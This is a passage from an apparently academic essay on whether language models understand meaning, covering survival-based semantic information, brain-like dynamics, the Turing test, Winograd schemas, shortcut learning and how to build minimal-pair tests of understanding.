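In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, a bacterium that swims towards food has semantic information, because scrambling what it detects would reduce its chance of surviving. The bacterium understands no language, but this doesn't contradict the theory, because they don't claim that semantic information is enough for understanding language. A language model may have no semantic information even if it correctly answers every question about Anna's bicycle. Anyone who makes survival a requirement for understanding has to explain why those correct answers are such weak evidence of understanding.

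Human readers are a harder case for the view that information means something to a system only if it affects the system's survival. Someone who reads in a novel that Anna sold a bicycle to Ben knows who has it, but scrambling that information wouldn't change the reader's chance of being alive next year. By this standard, most of what people read would mean nothing to them. A defender could require only that the reader maintain herself in general. But she meets that requirement equally for every sentence, so it can't be used to tell whether she has understood this one.

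Survival seems better at determining which information is important than what a sentence says. "A snake bit Ben" and "A scorpion bit Ben" mean different things, but if Ben's friends would do the same in either case, the survival-based method groups them together. *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* defends this method, but accepts that it departs from the usual sense of "semantic" and deliberately doesn't start from propositions (what sentences state).

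Sometimes survival depends on who did what to whom. Suppose a poisoned agent hears either "Anna gave the antidote to Ben" or "Ben gave the antidote to Anna", with equal probability, and has time to reach only one of them. The sentence provides 1 bit of semantic information. But an agent that always runs to the last person named would survive as often as one that understands the sentence, and would get the same score. Their results would differ only if the possible messages included sentences such as "Ben received the antidote from Anna", which would send the first agent to the wrong person. Distinguishing understanding from the last-name rule therefore still requires controlled changes of wording, which we could also use in a test that doesn't threaten anyone's life.

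The mathematics doesn't require the survival condition, and other researchers have kept much of it while relaxing or dropping that condition. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines semantic information as what a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence. A chess program could satisfy the goal part of this definition, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid goals that an outsider assigns, because the information would then have meaning for the outsider and not for the system. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, measures how scrambling information changes a system's future course, whether or not it affects survival. In *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), meaning comes from the model an agent uses to predict its surroundings, and the agent only observes. An account like this is much more favourable to systems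 trained on prediction.

### Boundaries and timescales

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on where one draws the line between system and environment, on the timescale, and on the starting probabilities. For example, the food-storing bird needs to know where its food is to survive a year, but not to survive a minute. For humans, they suggest a timescale between a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, and a century.

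The researcher also chooses the viability function. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from the system itself, unlike a goal imposed from outside, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that in their framework the scientist specifies it. They defend using continued existence because it applies to any physical system and is almost always necessary for achieving other goals. They also suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting probabilities that give the highest score, which might pick out agents automatically. This would make these choices less arbitrary, although the system with the highest score might not be the one whose understanding is in question.

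Whether a data centre has semantic information depends on the system and timescale considered. If the system is a running language model and the timescale is the few seconds it takes to answer, swapping one user's question for another's doesn't affect whether the program keeps running, so the questions carry no semantic information for it. But if the system also includes the building and its cooling equipment, and the timescale is an afternoon, scrambling the temperature readings would stop the cooling from matching the heat, and the machines might shut down. The larger system therefore has some semantic information, but it is about heat rather than the subjects of users' questions.

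The language model is the same in all three cases, but the result changes again if the system is the whole company and the timescale is several years. Customers would leave if the answers they got had nothing to do with their questions, and eventually the company would be unable to pay for electricity. So what customers write would carry semantic information, including who did what to whom.

If viability is defined as negative entropy, even shutting down a server might reduce its viability very little, because its parts, like those of a rock, can stay in the same orderly arrangement for years without power. To count the shutdown as a loss, the researcher would have to define viability as staying in operation. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), which suggests valuing an agent's computation by its effect on the agent's viability, allows different kinds of viability for different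 cases.

A robot that has to find its own charger looks like a better candidate, but a bigger battery lowers its score even when the robot knows just as much. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, four on each floor, and the robot remembers which one, so it has 3 bits of information. If its battery lasts long enough to try only one room, it needs all 3 bits. If it can search one whole floor, it needs only the 1 bit that identifies the floor. If it can search all eight rooms, it needs none.

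Words can also become semantic information for the robot. If it learns where the charger is by hearing someone say "The charger is in the kitchen", its response to "kitchen" affects whether it keeps running, but its response to "The lawyer saved the author" still doesn't. A flat battery is also much less final than death, because anyone can carry the robot to a socket.

If the same robot ran on mains power, it could give the same answers and find the same rooms, but its survival would no longer depend on how it used the word "kitchen". On a strict version of the requirement, the word would lose its meaning for the robot once it was plugged in, even if its behavior stayed the same. Few people would accept the same conclusion about a hospital patient who relies on nurses and machines to stay alive. She still understands the radio, even though her survival no longer depends on what she hears.

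## Whether understanding requires brain-like dynamics across scales

The patient's brain works in much the same way whoever keeps it supplied with oxygen and sugar. Some researchers think how it works is the important difference between people and computers. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their version biological computationalism. They published it in *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews* in 2026, and their summary appears in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026).

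Milinkovic and Aru's theory is about consciousness, and they don't claim that understanding language has the same requirements. They question substrate independence, the assumption that the right computation would produce a mind in any material. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes this assumption as built into computational functionalism. But Milinkovic and Aru don't think consciousness requires living tissue. They think a machine made of something else might be conscious if it computed the way a brain does.

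### How brains compute

Brains mix discrete and continuous processes. A neuron either fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, or doesn't, but this depends on voltages and chemical concentrations that vary continuously. In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, a talk about the paper, Milinkovic and Aru give several examples. Some neurons never spike and instead pass on smoothly varying signals, which can carry more bits per second than spikes. Dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, respond differently depending on the order in which the signals arrive. Groups of neurons produce electric fields that make their neighbours slightly more or less likely to fire.

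A functionalist can reply that digital computers can approximate continuous quantities as closely as needed. Suppose a neuron's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and fluctuates at random by a tenth of a millivolt. Sixteen bits distinguish 65,536 levels, so each step would be about 0.0015 millivolts, some 65 times smaller than the fluctuations. Rounding errors can grow, and the simulated neuron might eventually fire at different times from the real one, but the random fluctuations can grow too, so the real neuron wouldn't repeat itself exactly either.

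Milinkovic and Aru accept that computers can approximate continuity, but object that a brain's computation happens in physical time, whereas a program's steps only represent moments. You could pause a language model overnight while it was processing "The author was saved by the lawyer", and it would give the same answer in the morning. A brain can't stop and carry on from the same point. The difference is real, but the pause delays the model's answer without affecting whether it is correct.

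Scale inseparability is the claim that a brain's molecular, cellular and network levels can't be separated into independent layers. Engineers design computers with separate levels. A program can run on chips with different circuits if they share an instruction set (the list of basic operations a chip can carry out), so a programmer can ignore the transistors. Milinkovic and Aru think that nobody can similarly ignore a neuron's ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through), because changing them changes what the brain computes.

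They explain this partly by energy limits. Keeping the levels separate would take too much energy, so the brain reuses the same processes at several levels. Energy also affects what a brain can represent and how it learns.

In an earlier paper, Aru and colleagues suggested that consciousness might depend on specific processes in living organisms. *How in the world are we ever supposed to know* objected that they hadn't said which ones. The newer theory specifies hybrid computation, scale inseparability and energy limits that shape both. Milinkovic calls these conditions "at best necessary" and the list incomplete, so even a machine that met all of them might not be conscious.

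### What hungry mice see

Energy shortages can change how neurons represent what an animal sees. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 15% less, then let them eat their fill and recorded from neurons in their visual cortex. The currents that excite these neurons were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice and required an estimated 29% less energy. Yet the neurons fired just as often. Their electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6 or 7 millivolts closer to the level at which they fire.

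Saving energy made the neurons less precise. Each of these neurons responds most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and in the food-restricted mice they responded to a 32% wider range of angles. When the mice had to swim towards one striped pattern and avoid another, the food-restricted mice matched the well-fed mice if the stripes' angles differed by 10 degrees, but did worse at 7.5 degrees. Ten days of extra leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, restored the neurons' precision.

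The effect may differ by sex. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found no significant change in female mice, whose leptin levels fell much less than males', but they couldn't rule out a smaller effect.

Recording only how often the neurons fired would have missed the change, which supports Milinkovic and Aru's warning against studying one level alone. But Padamsey and colleagues reproduced the wider range of angles in a computer model by changing a simulated neuron's resistance and resting voltage. The computer wasn't short of energy, so energy limits can shape a brain's code without being necessary for another system to use that code. Developers make a similar trade-off when they store a language model's parameters with fewer digits, which saves energy but loses some accuracy.

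### From consciousness to understanding

The physicist Manlio De Domenico, who writes online as manlius, extended the theory to meaning. In a short post about the paper, he mentioned arguments that brain-like computation, along with "any genuine 'semantic control'", depends on hybrid dynamics across many scales under energy limits. The post doesn't define semantic control or give a separate reason for including it. One way to fill the gap is this:

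1. Consciousness requires brain-like dynamics.
2. Understanding requires consciousness.
3. Therefore, understanding requires brain-like dynamics.

Masi would accept the premise that understanding requires consciousness, and Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi would reject it. Evidence about ion channels and energy use doesn't help decide which view is right.

The premise that consciousness requires brain-like dynamics is also controversial. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Loginov and colleagues call his position "substrate flexibility", an intermediate view that allows consciousness in more than one kind of material. Schilling and Krauss (2026), in *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, find no evidence so far that any biological process is uniquely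 necessary, though they can't rule out an undiscovered one. They think consciousness depends on a continuous loop between a cognitive system, its body and its surroundings, and that all of these could in principle be simulated.

De Domenico may instead mean that responding to meaning requires brain-like dynamics, whether or not consciousness does. This claim is easier to test. If a program on an ordinary chip works out who saved whom, even in new sentences with different wording, it has some meaning-sensitive control without brain-like hardware. De Domenico could answer that this control isn't genuine. A functionalist would then ask for a task that only a system with the right dynamics could perform.

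Milinkovic's example of dendrites suggests that telling apart the same inputs in different orders might require brain-like dynamics. But "Anna sold a bicycle to Ben" and "Ben sold a bicycle to Anna" also differ only in order, and language models have access to the order of their tokens. Reacting quickly enough to control a body might also require such dynamics, though many robots already do this with digital processors. If no task requires brain-like dynamics, understanding could require them only if they are part of what understanding is. In that case, as with Searle's causal powers, good performance on behavioural tests would never be enough to establish understanding.

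### Replacing neurons one at a time

Schilling and Krauss use a well-known thought experiment against the view that consciousness needs biological tissue. Suppose surgeons gradually replace a woman's neurons with artificial parts that do the same job. She still talks and remembers as before, and it seems implausible that any one replacement would end her consciousness. We can ask the same about understanding. If half her neurons are artificial and she can still read a sentence and say who saved whom, at what point would she stop understanding it?

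Milinkovic and Aru can question whether the replacement parts do the same job as the neurons. A chip that fires whenever the original neuron would have fired may still lack the neuron's electric field, chemistry and way of using energy. If those features matter, an adequate replacement might also have to be a hybrid, energy-limited device, which their theory allows.

The functionalist can then ask what would happen if the surgeons left out one feature, such as the electric field. If the woman started making mistakes, the field would have a function, and engineers could try to reproduce it. If she went on speaking, reasoning and remembering exactly as before, it would be hard to say what the field had contributed to her understanding. Milinkovic and Aru could say it had contributed to her consciousness, but that matters to understanding only if understanding requires consciousness.

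Schilling and Krauss also mention existing sensory implants, motor prostheses, and the separate evolution of complex cognition in mammals, birds and cephalopods such as octopuses. None of these is strong evidence against Milinkovic and Aru. The implants and prostheses leave most of the brain in place, and the animals all have living neurons and limited energy. A more relevant example is a simulation based on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. When researchers connected it to a virtual body, the virtual fly began to groom itself and look for food. This suggests that software can reproduce some of what a brain does, although a fly's grooming falls far short of understanding a sentence.

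### Measuring the flow between scales

A tester who wanted to apply Milinkovic and Aru's condition would need a way to measure scale inseparability. Lionel Barnett and Seth developed a measure called dynamical independence that could help. A large-scale pattern is dynamically independent if its own past predicts its future as well as its past and the past of its parts do together. If X stands for the parts and Y for the pattern, the amount by which it falls short of independence is

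Dependence = I(Y_future; X_past | Y_past)

This is the number of bits that the parts' past adds to a prediction based on the pattern's own past.

Suppose a system has two switches, all four combinations of on and off are equally likely, and the pattern is the number of switches that are on. If the switches swap states at each step, that number never changes. Knowing which switch is on doesn't help predict the next number, so the dependence is zero. Suppose instead that the second switch copies the first. When exactly one switch is on, the next number is two if it is the first switch and zero if it is the second. Knowing which one is on therefore adds one bit of information about the next number. Exactly one switch is on half the time, so the average dependence for that step is half a bit.

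*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already suggested finding useful large-scale variables by minimising this kind of dependence. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) shows that if the parts' present state adds nothing to a prediction from the pattern's present state, the pattern's earlier states can't add anything either. Milinkovic emphasises that dendrites retain some of their history, but computers can do this too. For example, ELIZA's reply to "Bullies" depended on an earlier remark it had stored.

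Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, applied the measure to 14 people, of whom four received propofol, five xenon and five ketamine. The researchers used scalp electrodes to estimate activity in 46 brain regions, then searched for the large-scale patterns that depended least on those regions. Compared with wakefulness, this dependence fell under propofol and xenon, and after waking, those participants reported no experiences, apart from one who reported a vague sensation. Dependence rose under ketamine, which produced dreams, including one about discussing an abstract problem with acquaintances.

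Milinkovic and colleagues suggest that waking consciousness relies partly on integration across scales. But their score for dependence across scales was higher under ketamine than in people who were wide awake. In the talk, Milinkovic also reports that it was lower in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams. The score therefore doesn't simply rise with consciousness, and the researchers warn against equating emergence (their term for low dependence) with level of consciousness. The samples were tiny, and the main statistical test compared 100 repeated searches of each person's recordings, which can't make up for having so few people.

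Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*, found that the effects of the same three anaesthetics can also be tracked by measuring criticality, a state on the boundary between different kinds of dynamics. Changes under anaesthesia therefore don't show that integration across scales in particular is what matters. Milinkovic and colleagues also couldn't test whether molecules, cells and networks are inseparable, because the smallest parts they measured were whole brain regions. All the participants were unresponsive under the drugs, so nobody could check what they understood.

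When the measure is applied to a digital chip, the result varies greatly with the choice of parts and pattern. If the parts are transistor voltages and the pattern is the state of the program, the dependence should be close to zero, because engineers design chips so that small differences in voltage have no effect. A fault that made borderline voltages flip some of the program's bits would raise the dependence, but nobody would think it brought the chip closer to understanding anything.

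The same chip could run an accurate simulation of a brain, and if we counted the simulated neurons as the parts, the score should be similar to the brain's. *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models* (Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) has already used the measure on a simulated network, with five nodes. Because a simulation could score like a brain, a brain-like score is not enough to establish that a system has the physical dynamics that Milinkovic and Aru require. A low score can also mislead, because random noise can be dynamically independent without any causal structure, as *Software in the natural world* (2024) points out.

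Neuromorphic chips are designed to imitate networks of neurons, but some of them are digital. A tester would therefore have to measure the particular chip to find out whether it meets the condition, even though its design may make that seem more likely.

| What a tester measures | Digital chip | Neuromorphic chip | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow from parts to pattern | Should be near zero from transistors to program, but can be high within a simulation | Could be high if small variations in the circuits affect the chip's signals | Scalp recordings can estimate it for brain regions, but not for molecules or cells |
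| Whether repeated searches find the same independent patterns | Shows whether some patterns stand out, but not whether they concern meaning | Same as for a digital chip | In the anaesthesia study, searches agreed less under propofol and xenon |
| Effect of a disturbance | A lower supply voltage may change nothing until errors appear | An analogue chip's signals may change gradually | Anaesthetics affect consciousness and the ability to respond, so the cause of a change is hard to isolate |

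### "The Hydraulic Brain"

In the preprint *The Hydraulic Brain*, Gamal Eldin (2025) argues that understanding occurs when brain and body lock together and then release, in a sudden change comparable to water freezing, and that AI systems without bodies may be incapable of it. He used existing recordings from ten people using a device that spells words by flashing characters on a screen, and analysed 500 trials in which they were looking out for a particular character. He called five electrodes at the back of the head "brain" and six at the front, near the eye muscles, "body".

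The signals from the two groups of electrodes were strongly synchronised with almost no delay. Gamal Eldin treats this as evidence that brain and body were locked together, but he acknowledges that the front electrodes also pick up brain activity. Both groups may therefore have recorded the same electrical source through the head. He tried to rule this out with a measure that ignores synchrony with no delay, but the result was low, which is what a shared source would produce. He also found that each signal best predicted the other at a lag of 78 milliseconds, but the paper then treats this lag between signals as a moment 78 milliseconds after the flash.

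The sudden change was supposed to appear as a rise in entropy, here a measure of how irregular the signal is. Entropy rose in 58% of trials, but the average rise of 0.009 bits was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The size of the rise was unrelated to how strongly the signals predicted each other. Trials with a prediction score below 80 had an average rise of 0.008 bits, compared with 0.011 for those above 120, and the difference wasn't significant. These results show no detectable effect of passing a score of about 80, the point at which Gamal Eldin concludes that the lock switches on.

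Gamal Eldin didn't compare these trials with flashes that the participants were ignoring, so any flash might have produced the same pattern. He also had no record of whether participants recognised the character on each trial. He tested no AI system, so his data don't support his conclusions about AI. He describes neural networks as deterministic and without feedback during use, which doesn't fit chatbots well, since they usually choose tokens partly at random and take their own output as input. A better experiment on understanding could play the same sentences to people who do and don't know the language, record their brain activity, and ask them who did what to whom.

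## Behavioural tests that separate meaning from wording

Researchers can test a language model by asking it questions, without access to its internal states, but they need a way to distinguish answers based on a question's meaning from answers based on its wording. The best-known behavioural test, the Turing test, relies on a human judge to do this.

### The Turing test

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have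 no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, someone asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after about 30 seconds, is 105621, but the right answer is 105721. A computer could have answered correctly at once, but that would have made it seem less human.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with language models. The interrogator held two text conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. All the language models were prompted to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some were also given the persona of a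 young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later experiment, with 205 people from Prolific, the conversations lasted 15 minutes. This experiment used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
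| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators who can't tell a machine from a person should choose the machine about half the time, but so should interrogators who aren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators usually spotted it, so they weren't just guessing. Comparing the machine directly with a person also makes the result easier to interpret. Jones and Bergen's earlier paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used a simpler test with one conversation at a time. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, so GPT-4 seemed less human than people did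 even though it scored above half.

GPT-4.5 therefore passed, but it is hard to attribute this to understanding. It had the same parameters when it scored 36% without the persona and 73% with it, so it presumably understood English equally well both times. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can answer far more questions. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Interrogators asked about knowledge or tested reasoning in only 12% of games, and made small talk in 61%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, and ignorance of something was one of the better signs that a witness was human.

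Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than the person it competed with. That is a good reason to think GPT-4.5 is an excellent imitator. But a machine wins the game by showing whatever interrogators associate with people, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". An interrogator could use the five minutes to ask about Anna's bicycle in several ways, but most don't, so a tester interested in understanding does better to choose the questions in advance.

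### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of this kind in 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 discussed the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. A reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and demonstrations to get both versions right.

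A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. In the most famous one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). In Levesque's test, a program receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and says what the pronoun refers to. A program that always chooses the thing named last will choose the suitcase in both versions and be right in exactly one. A program that relies on any other cue that doesn't involve the changed word has the same problem, so it should score about 50%.

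The changed word can itself be a cue, which Levesque's rules tried to prevent. They disallow a schema about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, or so slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how hard such rules were to follow. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, produced about three schemas an hour. Other researchers later found that 37 of the 273 sentences in a standard version could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Association favours the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more than about repairing trees.

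In 2016, six programs entered the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, and the best scored 58% in a preliminary round of pronoun questions. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1% on the schemas, compared with around 95% for people. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, don't think this model had common sense. They quote a 2011 email from Douglas Hofstadter to Ernest Davis, one of those creators, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of problem without solving understanding. *Back to Square One* (2021), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, attributes the high scores to lenient scoring, cues that survived attempts to remove them, and leakage from models' enormous training texts.

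The result shows that a program can do very well at resolving a few hundred pronouns and still lack much of what the designers assumed it would need. This doesn't mean that models solved the schemas only by tricks.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface cue that lets a system answer a test correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studies a test that gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions linking them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The system has to choose between assuming that other search engines don't redirect to Google and assuming that they all do. Only the first assumption supports the claim.

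One test gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two assumptions makes the reason support the claim. The language model BERT scored 77% in its best run, three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao suspected a shortcut, so they removed the claims and reasons and trained BERT on the assumptions alone. Neither assumption is right or wrong without the rest of the argument, yet BERT still scored 71%. One cue was the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of questions, and choosing that assumption was right 61% of the time. Following this cue and guessing on the remaining questions would score only about 57%, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

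Niven and Kao then balanced the test by adding a copy of every question with the opposite claim, so that the other assumption became correct. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption is that other search engines redirect to it. Each cue then pointed to the right answer as often as to the wrong one. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

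Niven and Kao (2019) concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". The evidence is strong for the model they trained, but they trained it on only 1,210 questions, which were full of wording cues to the right answer. Another model, or BERT trained on better questions, might have learned something more useful.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in a task called natural language inference, in which a system has to say whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models relied on three rules, and wrote a test called HANS in which each rule often fails:

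| Rule: the second sentence follows if | Example where it fails |
|---|---|
| All its words are in the first sentence | "The lawyer was saved by the author", so "The lawyer saved the author" |
| It is an unbroken stretch of the first sentence | "The lawyer near the author slept", so "The author slept" |
| It is a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence | "If the lawyer slept, the author left", so "The lawyer slept" |

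Models trained on MNLI, a large collection of inference questions, did very badly on HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), a small version of BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS, but only 9.5% on the HANS questions where shared words suggest the wrong answer. Random guessing would get about half of those right, so 9.5% is good evidence that the model was relying on shared words.

*UNMASK* also describes a way to find shortcuts automatically and train a model to rely on them less. This raised the score on the misleading questions to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs, and lowered the MNLI score by less than a point. But 54.3% is still close to guessing, so making a model rely less on shortcuts doesn't by itself give it the ability that the shortcuts were replacing.

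Some newer models still do badly on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3% even with a few examples in its prompt. The overall score doesn't show why, because a model would get about 50% either by guessing or by always answering that the second sentence follows, which is correct for half the questions. Gemma's result can't be assumed to hold for models hundreds of times larger.

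### Building a test

These cases suggest a procedure for testing a claim such as the earlier one about who did what to whom.

1. Fix the distinction that should change the answer. Here it is which person did the saving.
2. Write minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in one small respect that changes the correct answer. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The lawyer was saved by the author" are a minimal pair for the question "Who saved someone?" Both mention the lawyer first, so a system that always names the first person gets one of them wrong.
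3. Add rewordings that keep the meaning, such as "The author was saved by the lawyer" for "The lawyer saved the author".
4. Run the test with part of the input removed. If the system sees the question and the two possible answers but not the sentence, it should get about half right. A much higher score means that something other than the sentence is giving the answer away.
5. Check whether the test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data.
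6. Collect answers from people for every item, including the rewordings.

Human answers matter because a rewording can change more than the tester intended. Kocijan and colleagues cite "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence" as a case where readers generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although the sentence seems to report the same event as Winograd's. A system that changes its answer here is doing what people do, so the change should not be counted as an error.

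Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, is harder to check. Developers often keep their training data secret, and even a complete search for the exact sentences would miss paraphrases and translations. A tester can write new items and compare the system's scores on the new and published ones. If it gets 95% on the published items and 75% on new ones that people find equally easy, it has probably seen some of the published ones. Davis wrote 60 more Winograd schemas in 2015 and never published them. But testing a commercial model sends the items to its developer, so a secret set may not stay secret after its first use.

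New test items also have to avoid patterns that are common in the training data. A hundred sentences about lawyers saving authors could all be new and still follow one of these patterns. Varying the verbs, people and sentence structures helps, and so does testing whether the system can use the same knowledge in an unfamiliar task.

### Scoring 100 minimal pairs

Suppose a tester writes 100 minimal pairs with two possible answers, then rewords each of the 200 sentences once. The usual score is the number of sentences the system gets right. The number of pairs in which it gets both sentences right is a better score, because the system has to change its answer when the meaning changes.

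Meaning-sensitive control also requires the answer to stay the same when only the wording changes, so the tester needs a second score that counts how many answers change under rewording. When only two answers are possible, a change means the system got either the original or the reworded version wrong.

For simplicity, suppose all the sentences are about a lawyer and an author.

| System | Sentences right (of 200) | Pairs right (of 100) | Answers that change under rewording (of 200) |
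|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the lawyer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always names the first person | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Guesses | About 100 | About 25 | About 100 |
| Right 90% of the time, independently | About 180 | About 81 | About 36 |
| Always right | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of sentences, each with two possible answers, and the words changed within a pair reverse the correct answer. Systems that ignore the changed words get half the sentences right but never both in a pair. A system that guesses at random also gets about half the sentences right, but it gets both right in about 25 pairs (½ × ½ × 100), usually between 17 and 33. If errors are independent, a system that is right 90% of the time gets both right in about 81 pairs (0.9 × 0.9 × 100). When a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, that system's answer changes if it gets exactly one version right, which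 happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

The rewording score means little on its own. A system that always names the lawyer looks perfectly stable even though it ignores the sentence, but this failure can be detected from its pair score.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. If a system gets 20 of 200 answers wrong, the mistakes could fall in 20 different pairs, leaving 80 pairs right, or in only 10, leaving 90. In *Back to Square One*, a model called RoBERTa got 89.7% of 272 Winograd sentences right but only 79.4% of the 136 pairs. Its 28 mistakes were in 28 different pairs, so in about a fifth of the pairs it gave the same answer to both sentences, as if the changed word weren't there. On pairs from WinoGrande, a larger collection that follows Levesque's rules less strictly, it got 71.5% of sentences right but only 58.5% of pairs.

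*Back to Square One* also tested a model on sentences with the two candidates removed. The model still solved about 40% of the Winograd pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the 79.4% therefore probably came from cues unrelated to who or what the sentence was about.

As with the bicycle sentences, a system could still pass by using a patched rule. It could get all 400 answers right by naming the last person if the sentence contains "by" and the first person if it doesn't, but it would get "The lawyer saved the author by the river" wrong.

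### Changing the details of maths problems

The best-known study of this kind also used irrelevant details like the river. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in school maths problems from an older test, GSM8K, to make new problems that need the same steps. Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. In another set, the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and scores fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data more than reasoning.

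Critics, including Desi Ivanova and colleagues, replied that many of the smaller drops could be due to chance and that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers. Both points apply to any test that uses variants. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score typically varies by about three points from one set to another, so a drop of two or three points is very weak evidence that the model does worse on the variants. If a variant changes 7 × 8 to 67 × 84, a wrong answer may mean only that the model is bad at multiplication. A fairer comparison would keep the arithmetic equally hard, or ask the model which operation to perform without calculating the answer.

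Neither objection explains the largest drops in accuracy from irrelevant remarks. Suppose Anna picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, five of them small, and the question is how many she has. A model that subtracts the five small apples has probably responded to the wording, since the numbers in such problems are usually needed for the answer. A defender could say that the model assumed, as a pupil might, that the teacher mentioned the small apples for a reason. The procedure therefore includes people's answers to the same problems, to show how often they make the same mistake.

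### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have mixed results, and differences between models are often larger than the average effect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An invalid argument can still have a believable conclusion, for example "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." A model judging validity should ignore whether the conclusion is true, but it might use believability as a shortcut. Comparing its answers with both the validity of the arguments and the believability of their conclusions shows which one it follows.

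On average, the models' answers agreed with validity 81.7% of the time and with believability 56.2% of the time. Six models scored above 95% on validity. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, agreed with validity 99.5% of the time and with believability 51.6%, about what one would expect if believability had no influence. The smallest Llama models agreed with believability more often than with validity, by 14.5 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the much larger Llama 3.3 70B agreed with validity only slightly more often than with believability.

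This is good evidence that the best models aren't relying on one shortcut, but it is less clear what they understood. Whether a syllogism is valid depends only on how words such as "all", "some" and "no" connect its terms, so replacing "roses" with a nonsense word doesn't change the right answer. A high score supports the claim that a model can use "all" correctly in these arguments, but it doesn't show whether the model understands the word "roses".

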